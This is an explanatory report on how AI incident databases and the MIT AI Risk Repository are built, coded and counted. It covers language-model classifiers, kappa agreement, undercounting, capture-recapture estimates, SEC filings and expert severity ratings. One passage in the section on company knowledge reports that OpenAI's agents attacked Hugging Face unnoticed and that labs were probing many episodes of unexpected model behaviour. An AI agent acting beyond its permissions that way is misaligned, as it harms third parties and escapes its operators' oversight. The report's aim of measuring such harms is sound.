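*Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes the classifier that Mylius developed for the tracker. The classifier makes two requests to a language model for each incident. In the first, the model reads the reports, summarises the incident, lists the harms and assigns categories from MIT's risk taxonomies. In the second, it rates the severity of each harm using only the structured list. Mylius separated the two requests because commentary in the original reports had contributed to wrong severity ratings.

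The tool stores a short justification for every decision and a confidence rating for each incident. Spot-checks suggested that it had rated about 20% of incidents one or two points higher or lower than a human would have.

The severity scale has since grown from 10 types of harm to 13, adding psychological harm, epistemic harm (damage to people's ability to know what is true) and child sexual exploitation and abuse. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *Harm Taxonomy* gives each type five levels, from "Negligible" to "Catastrophic", so an error of two levels is half the distance from the lowest to the highest.

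"Negligible" includes incidents with no reported harm of that type. A financial scam that injures nobody counts as negligible physical harm, so many negligible ratings don't mean AI has caused many minor injuries. The scale also can't capture harms that build up over many events, such as job losses, because the model rates one incident at a time. The tracker had classified 1,600 incidents by late 2026, according to the MIT AI Risk Repository's *How is AI harming us?* page.

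### Measuring agreement between coders

Researchers often check coding by asking two people to classify the same cases. The percentage on which they agree can be misleading, because two people who guessed would agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

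Suppose two coders sort 100 events into incidents and hazards. They both choose "incident" for 60 and "hazard" for 20. They disagree on the other 20, each choosing "incident" for ten of them. Their observed agreement is 0.80. Each coder chose "incident" 70% of the time, so by chance they would both choose "incident" in 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 of cases and "hazard" in 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. Chance agreement is therefore 0.58, and kappa is (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or about 0.52.

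Kappa also depends on how common each category is. If the coders had agreed on 85 incidents and five hazards and disagreed on the other ten, with each coder calling five of those hazards, their observed agreement would rise to 0.90. But kappa would fall to about 0.44, because with so few hazards, chance alone would produce agreement of 0.82.

For categories with a natural order, researchers can use a weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones. In the quadratic version, a disagreement of two levels counts four times as much as a disagreement of one level.

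### What agreement studies have found

The MIT AI Risk Initiative tested its tracker in June 2026 by having two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research independently code ten incidents. The reviewers then discussed their differences and agreed on final labels. Before that discussion, their agreement on the severity of harm, measured by quadratic weighted kappa, was only 0.31. It was 0.56 for risk level under the EU AI Act, which has tiers from minimal to unacceptable risk.

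The researchers compared labels from eight language models with the consensus labels. Several models matched or exceeded the human level of agreement on severity, but four did worse than chance on EU risk levels. After the researchers added five clarifications to the EU risk-level instructions, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 matched or exceeded human agreement on all five taxonomies tested.

The comparison favours the models because the human figure is the two reviewers' agreement with each other, while each model's figure is its agreement with the consensus. Suppose the reviewers agree on six incidents out of ten and settle the other four, two in favour of each. Each reviewer then matches the consensus on eight. A model that matches the consensus on six would reach the human baseline of 60% while doing worse than either reviewer.

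The researchers also tested the new instructions on the ten incidents they had used to write them. They plan a larger study, with a separate set of incidents held back for checking.

Other researchers have tested language models on different coding tasks. *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents* (2026) used a model to identify which work tasks AI had affected in each incident. *What Comes After Harm?* (2025) used GPT-4 Turbo to find out who responded to incidents recorded by AIAAIC and what they did to repair the harm. *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (2024) tested a taxonomy for AI security incidents.

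| Study | Task and sample | Agreement between humans | Agreement between model and humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIT AI Risk Initiative | Severity of harm, 10 incidents | 0.31 (weighted kappa) | Several models above 0.31 |
| MIT AI Risk Initiative | EU AI Act risk level, 10 incidents | 0.56 (weighted kappa) | Four of eight models below 0; Opus 4.6 at least 0.56 after new instructions |
| *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents* | Work tasks affected, 100 incidents | 0.89 (kappa) | 0.76, then 0.97 after new instructions |
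| *What Comes After Harm?* | Reparative actions and who took them, 200 incidents | — | 87% accuracy for actions, 79% for who took them |
| *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* | Security taxonomy, 5 incidents | 0.65 to 0.78 (agreement index) | About 0.55 |

The rows aren't directly comparable, because the tasks and measures differ. The accuracy figures aren't corrected for chance. The 0.97 comes from the same 100 incidents the researchers had used to improve their instructions, so it probably overstates how well the model would do on new incidents.

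The low figure for security incidents comes from 2024, and newer models might do better, but small samples remain a problem. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring*, which classified incident trends in April 2026, had only three or four model-human pairs per topic. One pair agreed perfectly, perhaps because the human had seen the model's labels.

The best-supported finding is that people can reliably identify which task an AI system was doing but often disagree about how serious the harm was. Severity charts therefore warrant more caution than sector charts, whoever did the coding.

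### Ambiguities in the reports themselves

Better coders can't solve every problem, because many reports leave out important facts. Paeth and colleagues published a study in 2025 of the difficulties that arise in AIID's collection of more than 750 incidents. They identified four that recur:

- **Unclear timing.** Some harms have no obvious start or end, as in the Dutch benefits scandal.
- **Repetition.** The same system can fail many times in nearly the same way. US regulators opened an investigation into Tesla's Autopilot after more than a dozen fatal accidents, for example, and reports of such investigations may give too little detail to separate the crashes.
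- **Harm to society.** YouTube's recommendation system allegedly showed more content about election fraud to people who already doubted the result. It is hard to identify any one viewer whom this harmed.
- **Missing knowledge.** Editors rarely know the technical details of a system, and sometimes nobody does, because the logs no longer exist. Whether the harm would have happened without AI is also a question about events that never took place.

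Paeth and colleagues propose remedies for repetition and missing knowledge, but leave the problems of unclear timing and harm to society largely open. For repetition, they suggest variants and specialised databases, such as one for political deepfakes, in which experts can apply narrower rules to a single type of incident. Clearer definitions and examples reduce disagreement between annotators, but the researchers found that some remains, partly because annotators have different personal and cultural experiences.

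They recommend recording the uncertainty when information is missing. They point to the Goals, Methods, and Failures taxonomy, which covers what a system was for, how it worked and why it failed. Its annotators mark each label as "known" or "potential", quote the relevant text and explain their reasoning, so later editors can upgrade or downgrade the label.

Pittaras and McGregor (2022), in *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents*, suggest that annotators fill gaps by looking at earlier incidents with similar goals and methods. This is a sensible way to form a hypothesis, but if annotators often follow earlier guesses, a common label may become more common without any new evidence. Researchers who count causes of failure should separate the "known" labels from the "potential" ones.

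Paeth and colleagues looked for incidents that were difficult to handle with AIID's methods, so their study doesn't show how common each problem is. All five had first-hand experience of AIID or its taxonomies, which gave them detailed knowledge of the editing but meant they were partly assessing their own work.

### Speed against traceable judgement

AIID's method depends heavily on what its editors notice. In a roundup for the AI Incident Database (2026), an editor says reports of manipulated media around an election in Kosovo led him to search local coverage and then work backwards in time. This produced a cluster of incidents from Kosovo, but he warns against treating it as a measure of how often such harms happen there. Language also affects what AIID collects. In March 2023, more than 99% of its reports were in English, according to Hoffmann and Frase.

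Atherton and McGregor list other biases for editors to watch for, such as readily accepting weak allegations against a company they already distrust. They advise editors to ask themselves what evidence would change their minds.

AIM depends less on any one person's interests, and its entries for two days in early December covered events in South Korea, Taiwan, Vietnam, Hungary and Brazil. But its software can repeat the same misreading across thousands of entries, whereas different editors are more likely to make different mistakes. Its errors can also distort comparisons between subjects. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts AIM's reports into 14 themes and tracks each theme's share of coverage. If the software records later articles about an old event as new events, themes with long court cases could gain share without any new harm.

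Both databases let readers check individual decisions. An AIID reader can compare an editor's summary with the full text of the sources, and editors should leave a note when they depart significantly from the usual rules. Unlike AIID, AIM includes an explanation for every label, but a model's explanation may not reflect how it reached the label. In the Hyderabad entry, the explanation contradicts the summary beside it.

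AIM's speed outweighs its errors when researchers are looking for recent cases, because they can discard the false ones. AIID is the better starting point for a claim about a particular case, because someone has already checked the record against its sources. Neither is reliable enough for a precise count without further checking.

The OECD could make AIM's totals much more useful by having people check a random sample of the roughly 900 entries that AIM adds each month. If two people independently reviewed 100 entries and found that 20% had the wrong label, the true error rate would probably be between 12% and 28%. Reviewing 100 entries a month would be about eight times CSET's pace, but the reviewers would answer only one question about each entry.

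## What incident counts measure and what they miss

Checking AIM's entries would uncover mistakes about recorded events, but not harms that were never recorded. A harm is counted only if someone notices it and connects it with AI, someone publishes an account of it, and a curator or the curator's software finds that account and accepts it under the inclusion criteria.

Harms can go uncounted at any of these steps. A patient may never learn that software misread a scan. A shop that refunds a customer for its chatbot's mistake has no reason to tell a newspaper. If a small local paper does run the story, AIID's editors may not come across it.

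The last step can also let in events that involve no harm. In June 2026, the OECD's AIM list included a web application that Mexican students built to predict forest fires. The software labelled it a hazard on the grounds that it could plausibly lead to preventing harm.

### How a count can triple while AI gets safer

Suppose, with invented numbers, that people use an AI system 100 million times in one year and 200 million times in the next. The system becomes safer, so harms fall from 10 per million uses to 6. Meanwhile, newspapers take more interest in AI and the curators improve their searches. Each percentage in the table is a share of the row above it.

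| Step | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Harms that happen | 1,000 | 1,200 |
| Harms that someone notices | 500 (50%) | 600 (50%) |
| Harms that someone reports publicly | 50 (10%) | 120 (20%) |
| Harms that curators find | 25 (50%) | 75 (62.5%) |
| Harms that curators accept | 20 (80%) | 60 (80%) |

The incident count triples from 20 to 60, even though each use has become 40% less likely to cause harm. The number of harms rises by a factor of only 1.2. The rest of the increase comes from greater press interest, which contributes a factor of 2, and better searching, which contributes a factor of 1.25 (1.2 × 2 × 1.25 = 3).

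An analyst can turn such a count into a rate by dividing it by exposure, but the right measure of exposure depends on the system. It might be miles driven for a self-driving car, conversations for a chatbot or applications screened for a hiring tool. These units can't sensibly be added together, so a single rate for all AI would mean little.

In this example, an analyst who knew the exact number of uses would still get the trend wrong. Recorded incidents rise from 0.2 per million uses in the first year to 0.3 in the second, while the true rate of harm falls. To correct for this, the analyst would also need to know that the share of harms reaching the database had grown from 2% to 5%.

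The share of harmful events that get recorded is much harder to measure than how much people use AI, and it can be tiny. In the self-harm example from the April 2026 comparison, AIID had 12 matching records for 2025, against an estimated 4 million conversations with a harmful response.

### Incidents as a share of AI news

In the OECD's February 2026 study, which uses AIM's data, media-reported incidents and hazards rose from 92 a month in 2022 to 324 a month in 2025. AIM's software retrieves about 1,000 AI-related events a day, so the 2025 figure would be roughly 1% of the monthly total.

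The OECD has also tracked incidents as a share of all AI-related events in the news. In a January talk at a research conference in Singapore, the OECD (2026) reported that this share was stable while the number of incidents was rising. By June, the OECD stated on AIM's public page that incidents had "gone down as a share of all AI news". If the share had stayed constant from 2022 to 2025, AI news as a whole would also have grown about three and a half times.

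Dividing incident counts by the volume of AI news corrects for growing interest in AI, but it doesn't produce a rate of harm. If companies launch more products and journalists write about every launch, incidents make up a smaller share of AI news even if safety hasn't changed. Coverage can also fall as use grows, for example when a tool becomes so ordinary that journalists stop writing about it.

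AIID has grown at a similar pace. Booth reported in TIME that its incidents rose 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, and a third year at that pace would have made the total increase about 3.4-fold. The similarity to AIM's figure is weak evidence that harm grew as fast, because both databases depend on press coverage and would grow if coverage did.

The OECD's 14 themes include synthetic media, child safety, cyberattacks, privacy and health. Over the period, some themes grew as a share of coverage, some fluctuated, and others declined. A theme's share can fall even as its number of incidents grows. For example, a theme that shrank from 20% of the total in 2022 to 10% in 2025 would have gone from about 18 entries a month to 32.

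### What newspapers choose to cover

Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, examined how coverage of AI risks varies between countries and between political camps. They searched an index of online news for 40 AI-related terms, nine of which came from articles in AIID. Their sample contained 31,252 English-language articles from January 2022 to October 2024, drawn from 115 news sites in the US, the UK, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa.

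GPT-4o identified about two-thirds of the articles in the sample as describing an effect of AI. The researchers then used a language model to sort the negative effects into the MIT AI Risk Repository's seven domains.

Socioeconomic and environmental risks were the most common subject overall, while risks from how people interact with AI received less attention. Indian and Israeli outlets devoted a substantially smaller share of their articles to socioeconomic and environmental risks than outlets in the other four countries did. Within the US, left-leaning outlets wrote most about these risks, and right-leaning outlets wrote most about malicious actors and misuse.

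The differences between countries may partly reflect real differences in how people there use AI. That explains the political split less well, because both groups of American outlets were covering the same country. A curator who followed only one group would get a different idea of which harms are most common than a curator who followed only the other.

The study's sample also has gaps. The researchers could download only 17.5% of the articles they selected, because many of the others had disappeared or were behind paywalls. Their results therefore describe free news sites better than subscription ones. They also don't cover news in other languages.

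Non-English reporting is particularly important for recording scams, because the same fraud can use a different trusted person or institution in each country. In its roundup of incidents added from February to April 2026, the AI Incident Database (2026) gave this as one reason reporting from outside the English-speaking world is so important to its records. It added 109 incident numbers in that period, many of them after editors searched for non-English cases they had missed.

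The database added 148 incident numbers over the next three months, a 36% increase, but this doesn't show whether harm increased, because the counts depend on when editors found each case. Atherton warns that the delay between an event and its incident number varies considerably. The delay also makes the counts for recent months too low until editors catch up.

Databases can also influence press coverage. An AI Incident Database roundup described deepfake fraud as a default business model for criminals, and The Guardian later took up the analysis in an article on industrialised fraud, according to the database. If such articles prompt other journalists to look for similar cases, the database will receive more reports of the harm it has already highlighted.

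### Harm to workers in two databases

Some harms are in the databases but hard to find. In *Does artificial intelligence harm labour?*, Ledford (2025) searched AIM and AIID for incidents affecting workers to see how useful the two databases would be to policymakers.

Ledford used AIM's category for affected groups to search for incidents affecting "workers" in the US between January 2023 and August 2024. The search returned 600 incidents with 6,744 news reports. At the time, AIM's incidents included events that had not happened yet, which were labelled as future threats. This label applied to 35% of the worker incidents, compared with 25% of incidents in the whole database. Among worker incidents in arts, entertainment and recreation, it applied to 70%.

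AIID had no equivalent filter, so Ledford downloaded all 721 of its incidents and searched their reports for seven terms, such as "hiring", "scheduling" and "worker death". The searches found 126 incidents, and after reading the reports he kept 57 in which AI had already contributed to harm or risk in the workplace. Relevance varied widely by term. All six matches for "scheduling" were relevant, but only 11 of the 33 for "compensation" were.

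AIM's higher count does not mean that it contains ten times as much evidence of harm to workers. About 390 of its 600 incidents remain after future threats are excluded. Even then, the figures being compared cover different periods and places and depend on different judgements about what counts. Ledford, for example, left out errors in administering unemployment benefits because they happen outside the workplace.

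Ledford's study only examined incidents already in the databases, so it also can't show how many workplace harms the press ignored. But it does identify another way harms can be missed. A policymaker who searched AIID for one or two obvious terms could overlook relevant incidents that its editors had published.

### What companies know

Large AI companies track incidents, but most of that information remains confidential, according to NRAT's *ОЕСР* (2026), in which Ukraine's national repository of academic texts summarises the OECD study. US law imposes no broad duty on developers to tell the public about dangerous model behaviour, as Merken and Scarcella explained in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (2026). Curators who rely on the press usually have to wait for a company, victim or journalist to disclose an incident.

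In 2026, Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, told OpenAI that OpenAI's agents had attacked it several weeks earlier. OpenAI hadn't known about the attack until then. In September, OpenAI itself disclosed six more incidents involving its agents, all from the previous six months (Wheatley, *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'*, 2026).

Later that month, the news site Axios reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of episodes of unexpected model behaviour. *Frontier AI ‘Incidents’ go from a Trickle to a Flood* (Parekh, 2026) quotes Axios's assessment that the problem is "orders of magnitude more complex than what is publicly known".

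The investigations may have involved more episodes than there were entries in AIM, which then had about 17,930, covering every kind of AI and many countries. The OECD's list did include a halt in OpenAI's training of advanced models, in an entry dated 27 September, after the halt was in the news.

However, the two totals aren't comparable, because an episode is behaviour that someone wants to investigate, and it may have harmed nobody. AIID's editors would normally exclude an episode that was confined to a test. The disclosures are strong evidence that companies hold relevant information that curators can't see, but they don't show how many of the hidden episodes would count as incidents.

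### What companies tell investors

Public companies in the US have to file regular reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and these could reveal incidents that newspapers missed. Two studies have instead searched the filings for incidents that were already public.

Chincholikar and Chawla (2026), in *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, began with 1,389 AIID incidents from 2019 to 2026. They registered their research design in advance. They could link 307 of the incidents to 21 US-listed companies, and for each one they read the company's annual, quarterly and special-event filings over the following 12 months. They recorded the strongest disclosure they found on a four-level scale:

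1. the company disclosed the specific incident
2. it disclosed a directly related legal consequence
3. it gave only a general warning about the same technology or kind of harm
4. it disclosed nothing related

The companies identified the specific incident in only four of the 307 cases, or 1.3%. Omitting the other 303 wasn't necessarily illegal, because securities rules mainly cover information that matters to investors, and a harm can be serious for its victim without affecting the finances of a very large company.

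Allmendinger and colleagues asked the easier question of whether companies had disclosed the same type of risk. Of the 9,001 incidents they gathered from AIID, AIAAIC and AIM, 2,230 involved at least one company registered with the SEC. Of those, 1,901 had the filings they needed from both before and after the incident.

The researchers found many more matches with a looser test. When they compared incidents and filings by MIT's seven broad risk domains, the companies had still missed 42% of the incidents. When they counted any AI harm in the filings as a match, the companies had missed 26%.

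Two coders checked 94 of the incidents that had a match and agreed that, for 89 of them, the matching passage described the harm. But a passage can describe the same kind of harm without indicating that it has happened.

Together, the studies suggest that filings are a poor source of incidents missing from the databases. Companies often warn investors about a type of harm but very rarely name a case, even one anybody can look up in AIID. They seem unlikely to be more forthcoming about cases nobody else knows of. The studies can't test this directly because they started from incidents already in the databases.

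### Estimating how many incidents nobody recorded

Ecologists use a method called capture–recapture to estimate the number of animals they can't see. They catch some fish in a lake, mark them and put them back. Later they catch a second batch and check how many are marked. If a fifth are, the first batch was probably about a fifth of all the fish.

The same reasoning can apply to two databases. Suppose that *N* incidents have happened, that database A contains *n*₁ of them and database B contains *n*₂, and that *m* are in both. If B's curators find incidents independently of A's, the share of B's incidents that are also in A should be about the same as the share of all incidents that are in A:

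*m* / *n*₂ = *n*₁ / *N*, and therefore *N* = *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m*

If database A held 200 incidents and database B held 150, with 30 in both, the estimated total would be 200 × 150 / 30 = 1,000 incidents. The two databases together would hold 320 different incidents (200 + 150 − 30), so about 680 would be in neither.

The method fails if both curators read the same newspapers. Suppose 1,000 incidents happened but newspapers covered only 400. Each curator independently finds half of those 400, so each database has 200 incidents, and 100 are in both. The estimate is then 200 × 200 / 100 = 400, which is the correct number of reported incidents but leaves out the 600 that no newspaper covered.

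Famous cases lower the estimate further. Suppose 100 of the 400 incidents reported in newspapers were front-page news, and each curator finds 80 of these but only 120 of the other 300. Each database still has 200 incidents, but the expected overlap grows to 112, with 64 famous incidents (0.8 × 80) and 48 obscure ones (0.4 × 120). The estimate falls to about 357, below the 400 that newspapers reported.

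AIID and AIM have this problem because both draw heavily on news, and some of the articles AIM's software collects will cover the same stories people submit to AIID.

Matching errors can instead make an estimate too high. If a researcher doesn't realise that two records describe the same event, *m* will be too small and the estimate will rise. Splitting one collision into three AIM entries also raises the estimate. A plausible-looking result might therefore combine several large errors, and it would still tell us nothing about harms that the press never reported.

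A more useful second list would come from people who learn of harms in some other way, such as insurers or hospitals. SEC filings would be a poor choice. With only four matches, one more match would cut the estimate by a fifth. Companies may also be more likely to mention an incident after newspapers have covered it, which would make the estimate too low.

### Which uses survive

Curators accept much of this criticism. The OECD acknowledges that AIM probably covers only a subset of the world's incidents and hazards, and calls it a useful starting point for building evidence. It says it began with media reports because many other incidents are never made public. Atherton and McGregor describe AIID's contents as "publicly documented allegations" and don't claim to have settled whether each one is true. On this view, the databases are meant to record what people have documented, so criticising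 them for not counting every incident misses their purpose.

The reply is a fair defence of the databases, but many people who quote their totals still treat them as complete counts. Booth's article in TIME used AIID's growth as evidence that AI's potential to cause harm had become clearer. The number of recorded incidents did rise, but more reporting or more editing could also have caused the increase.

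Incomplete coverage matters much less for showing that a kind of harm can happen, because one well-documented case is enough. The databases are also a good source of cases for studying causes, as long as researchers don't assume those cases are typical.

Incident counts can also provide early warnings. In its spring roundup, the AI Incident Database reported a pronounced cluster of incidents involving AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with some independence. A safety team could act on that report without knowing how common such incidents were.

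A total can also serve as a minimum count of incidents if researchers have removed duplicates and confirmed that the events happened. They would need to describe AIID's unverified cases as alleged. The OECD's study is good evidence about its subject, which is how media attention to different AI harms changes.

Incident counts are a much weaker basis for ranking companies. AIID publishes the number of incidents linked to each developer, but Atherton and McGregor warn that these counts reflect how editors currently tag records and may change when editors clean up old records. A company can also have a higher count because it has more users, journalists watch it more closely or it discloses more of its own failures. OpenAI's six disclosures in September could make it look worse than a competitor that had similar incidents but kept them private.

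## Building a catalogue of risks from published documents

Risk catalogues collect published warnings about AI, so they can include dangers that have never led to a reported harm. A company can keep its failures out of incident databases by not disclosing them, but it can't stop other people from writing about what might go wrong.

In *The AI Risk Repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) explain how they built MIT's catalogue. The March 2026 version of their paper covers 1,725 risks from 74 frameworks. They define an AI risk broadly, as "the possibility of an unfortunate occurrence" associated with developing or deploying AI, so the catalogue can include risks as different as plagiarism and pandemics.

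### Finding the source frameworks

On 4 April 2024, the researchers searched Scopus, a large index of academic papers, and seven preprint servers. They looked for English-language documents whose titles, abstracts or keywords mentioned AI, a risk or harm, and a framework, taxonomy or review. They also checked the reference lists of the documents they included, looked for later work that cited those documents, and asked experts what the search had missed.

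Two researchers screened the titles and abstracts using ASReview, a program that learns from its users' decisions. They labelled a random sample of 264 records, and the program then put the records most likely to be relevant at the top of the list. The researchers planned to stop after 50 irrelevant records in a row if they had also met three other conditions. One condition was finding four important papers they already knew about, but they found only three because a bug had left the fourth several thousand places down the list. When they switched to a different machine learning model, the missing paper was among the first two records.

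| Stage | Documents |
|---|---|
| Unique records found | 17,288 |
| Records screened | 7,945 |
| Records left unscreened under the stopping rule | 9,343 |
| Full texts assessed | 91 |
| Frameworks in the first release | 43 |
| Later suggestions, May 2024 to December 2025 | 122 |
| Frameworks added from those suggestions | 31 |

Of the first 43 frameworks, 21 came from the database search, 13 from following citations and nine from experts. All 31 later additions came from suggestions, so experts and other outsiders have proposed 40 of the 74 frameworks. Authors who know about the project are probably more likely to have their work included.

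According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Updates* (2024), at least one reviewer screens each suggested document, and the team publishes a record of what it includes and excludes. To qualify, a document must propose its own classification of risks and apply to more than one sector and place. The catalogue could therefore omit a risk that only hospital specialists write about.

The researchers also exclude documents about a single category of risk, a rule they added after registering their protocol. The rule is hard to apply consistently. For example, they included a framework by Hammond and colleagues on what can go wrong when AI systems interact, even though all of its risks fall into one subdomain of the repository's taxonomy.

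### Extracting and coding each risk

A researcher copies each risk category and subcategory from a framework into a spreadsheet, keeping the original wording and noting the page number. A risk that appears in ten frameworks therefore has ten entries. Two of the 74 frameworks contributed no entries because they had no distinct risk categories.

The researchers developed their taxonomies by best-fit framework synthesis. In this method, researchers choose an existing framework and try to code their data with it. They look for themes in whatever doesn't fit, revise the categories and repeat the process until the framework fits all the relevant data.

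For the domain taxonomy, the team started with a 2022 framework by Weidinger and colleagues, which sorts the risks of language models into six areas. One researcher coded 100 risks and found many about system failures and security that had no suitable category, so the team added a seventh area and several subdomains. After coding another 100 risks and then the remaining 577 from the first release, they had 23 subdomains. They later added a 24th, multi-agent risks.

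| Domain | Subdomains | Share of risks | Share of documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Discrimination and toxicity | 3 | 14% | 70% |
| 2. Privacy and security | 2 | 13% | 67% |
| 3. Misinformation | 2 | 5% | 47% |
| 4. Malicious actors and misuse | 3 | 16% | 73% |
| 5. Human–computer interaction | 2 | 7% | 52% |
| 6. Socioeconomic and environmental harm | 6 | 19% | 77% |
| 7. AI system safety, failures and limitations | 6 | 26% | 78% |

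The causal taxonomy grew out of a 2016 framework by Yampolskiy on how AI might become dangerous. Coders now answer three questions about each risk:

- **Entity:** does a human or an AI system cause it?
- **Intent:** is it an expected or an unexpected result of pursuing a goal?
- **Timing:** does it occur before or after deployment?

Each question also has an "other" option for risks that are ambiguous or fit both answers.

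Suppose a framework includes the risk that someone could use a language model to write fake news for political gain. Coders would record the entity as human, the intent as intentional and the timing as post-deployment. The risk could belong under misinformation or malicious use, but coders have to choose the most relevant subdomain. Subdomain 3.1 covers false information that AI spreads inadvertently, so this risk goes under 4.1, which covers disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale.

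Small differences in how a framework words a risk can change its intent code, even when the harm to a job applicant would be the same. A warning that developers could deliberately build a biased system is coded as intentional. A warning about bias from incomplete training data is coded as unintentional, and a general warning that AI may be biased is coded as "other".

One person codes each risk and discusses difficult cases with the team. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that having two people extract and code every entry would reduce errors, and that they haven't formally tested whether outsiders would use the categories in the same way. Of the 1,725 entries, they could assign 1,506 to a domain and 1,480 to the causal categories. The total includes 87 entries that they rejected from the causal coding because these didn't meet their definition of a risk.

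### From 43 frameworks to 74

The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025) lists four versions. The last column of the table gives the number of new risks per new framework.

| Version | Frameworks added | Total frameworks | Risks added | Risks per new framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 43 | 43 | About 770 | 18 |
| December 2024 | 13 | 56 | About 300 | 23 |
| April 2025 | 9 | 65 | About 600 | 67 |
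| December 2025 | 9 | 74 | About 200 | 22 |

The rounded additions add up to about 1,870, so the paper's total of 1,725 is the better figure. That total had not changed by November 2026. The older figures of 65 frameworks and 1,600 risks still appear in some places, including the end of the December 2025 announcement and the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *About Us* page.

More than half of the growth since the first release came from the nine frameworks added in April 2025. These frameworks divide risks unusually finely, with about three times as many entries per framework as in the other updates, so the 600 entries added in four months do not represent 600 newly discovered dangers.

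Some entries are based on real incidents rather than predictions. Two of the frameworks added in December 2025 derived their categories from incidents, one from 499 cases and the other from 135. A harm may therefore be prominent in both the repository and an incident database partly because both reflect the same events.

### What the percentages measure

Every entry counts equally in the repository's percentages. Suppose a catalogue draws on ten frameworks, all of which list biased hiring and one of which also lists attacks on power grids. Biased hiring has ten entries and grid attacks have one, so biased hiring looks ten times as important.

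Suppose the document that listed grid attacks had split them into three entries, for malware, drones and false sensor data. Their share of the catalogue would rise from 9% (1 in 11) to 23% (3 in 13), even though the danger to the power grid would be unchanged.

In the real repository, too, a category's share of the entries is a poor guide to how many documents discuss it. Toxic content accounts for 8% of the entries and cyberattacks and weapons for 5%, but 33% of the documents discuss toxic content and 60% discuss cyberattacks and weapons. Authors can easily split toxic content into separate risks, such as hate speech, violence and pornography. Multi-agent risks and false information each make up 3% of the entries, although multi-agent risks appear in 7% of documents and false information in 37%.

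Counting documents instead of entries corrects for a document that splits a risk into several entries, but not for documents that repeat each other. The repository includes three frameworks by Weidinger and colleagues, from 2021, 2022 and 2023. The first two cover the same 13 subdomains, and the third adds two more. Each counts as a separate document, although they are successive versions of one team's work. The MIT researchers also used the 2022 version as the starting point for their domain taxonomy.

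Some percentages are also based on very few entries. Only two documents discuss the welfare and rights of AI systems. The causal percentages for this subdomain are all 33% or 67%, so they may cover as few as three risks.

When the repository launched, ITPro's *MIT just launched a new database tracking the biggest AI risks* reported that the repository's sources attributed 51% of risks to AI systems and 34% to humans. ITPro summed this up as "it's the machine's fault". By March 2026, the figures were 42% and 38%. Added documents caused the change, so it doesn't show that AI had become less to blame. The original figures also partly reflected how the documents were worded, because a coder who reads that "AI may discriminate" will usually name AI as the cause, even if people chose the data that made it discriminate.

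Slattery and colleagues recognise that they haven't captured how likely or severe the risks are. But they also suggest that regulators could use training requirements for the 37% of risks attributed to human decisions and technical standards for the 42% attributed to AI. Those percentages are a poor guide to how regulators should divide their effort, because one human decision could cause more harm than a hundred minor software errors.

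The percentages are more useful for finding gaps in the literature. The median framework covers eight of the 24 subdomains, and none covers more than 20. A company that has based its risk assessment on a single framework can check the full list for risks it left out. It would still need other evidence to decide which of the missing risks matter.

### Asking experts about severity

The MIT AI Risk Initiative's "Priority Risks" project tries to supply that evidence. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study with 272 participants and three rounds in late 2025. In a Delphi study, experts answer questions anonymously, read one another's reasoning and can revise their answers in later rounds.

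The experts considered the repository's 24 subdomains, rating severity only for those in which they had expertise. For each of those, they distributed probability across five levels of harm over the next five years. The highest level, "catastrophic", meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation. They did this for a "business as usual" scenario, in which nobody adds new measures against AI risks, and a "pragmatic mitigations" scenario, in which governments and organisations make cost-effective efforts to reduce them.

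The table compares the five risks with the highest average severity with their share of the repository's entries.

| Risk | Share of entries | Average severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | Chance with mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 5% | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 1% | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 5% | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
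| Power centralisation | 4% | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False information | 3% | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5% to 10% |

Competitive dynamics, the risk that developers or countries racing one another will release unsafe systems, is tied for the highest severity score but has only 1% of the entries. Toxic content has eight times that share and isn't in the top five. The experts' ratings suggest that how often a risk is mentioned is a poor measure of how severe it is.

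The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe under business as usual. With pragmatic mitigations, five stayed above 10%: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, power centralisation, environmental harm, and inequality and unemployment. These probabilities can't be added, because one disaster could belong to several categories. Saeri and colleagues point out that an AI system that helps someone make a bioweapon could count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons.

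The average severity score also hides differences between risks. Suppose experts give one risk a 55% chance of level 3 harm and a 45% chance of level 4, and give another risk probabilities of 5%, 15%, 30%, 30% and 20% for levels 1 to 5. Both average 3.45, but the second has a 20% chance of catastrophe (level 5) and the first has none. The chance of catastrophe is therefore more informative than the average for anyone mainly worried about the worst outcomes.

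The scale is rough. The paper describes "severe" financial harm as $100 million to $10 billion and "catastrophic" harm as more than $100 billion, which leaves no level for a $50 billion loss. Experts may also have imagined very different policies when they read "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts".

The results summarise experts' beliefs and don't measure how often such harms happen. They also depended on the question asked. Overreliance on AI ranked 20th for severity but eighth when all the experts chose the three risks that concerned them most. The panel may not be fully independent of the repository, because many of the study's authors took part as experts, and the author list includes people who wrote source frameworks, such as Scott McLean and Eli Sherman.

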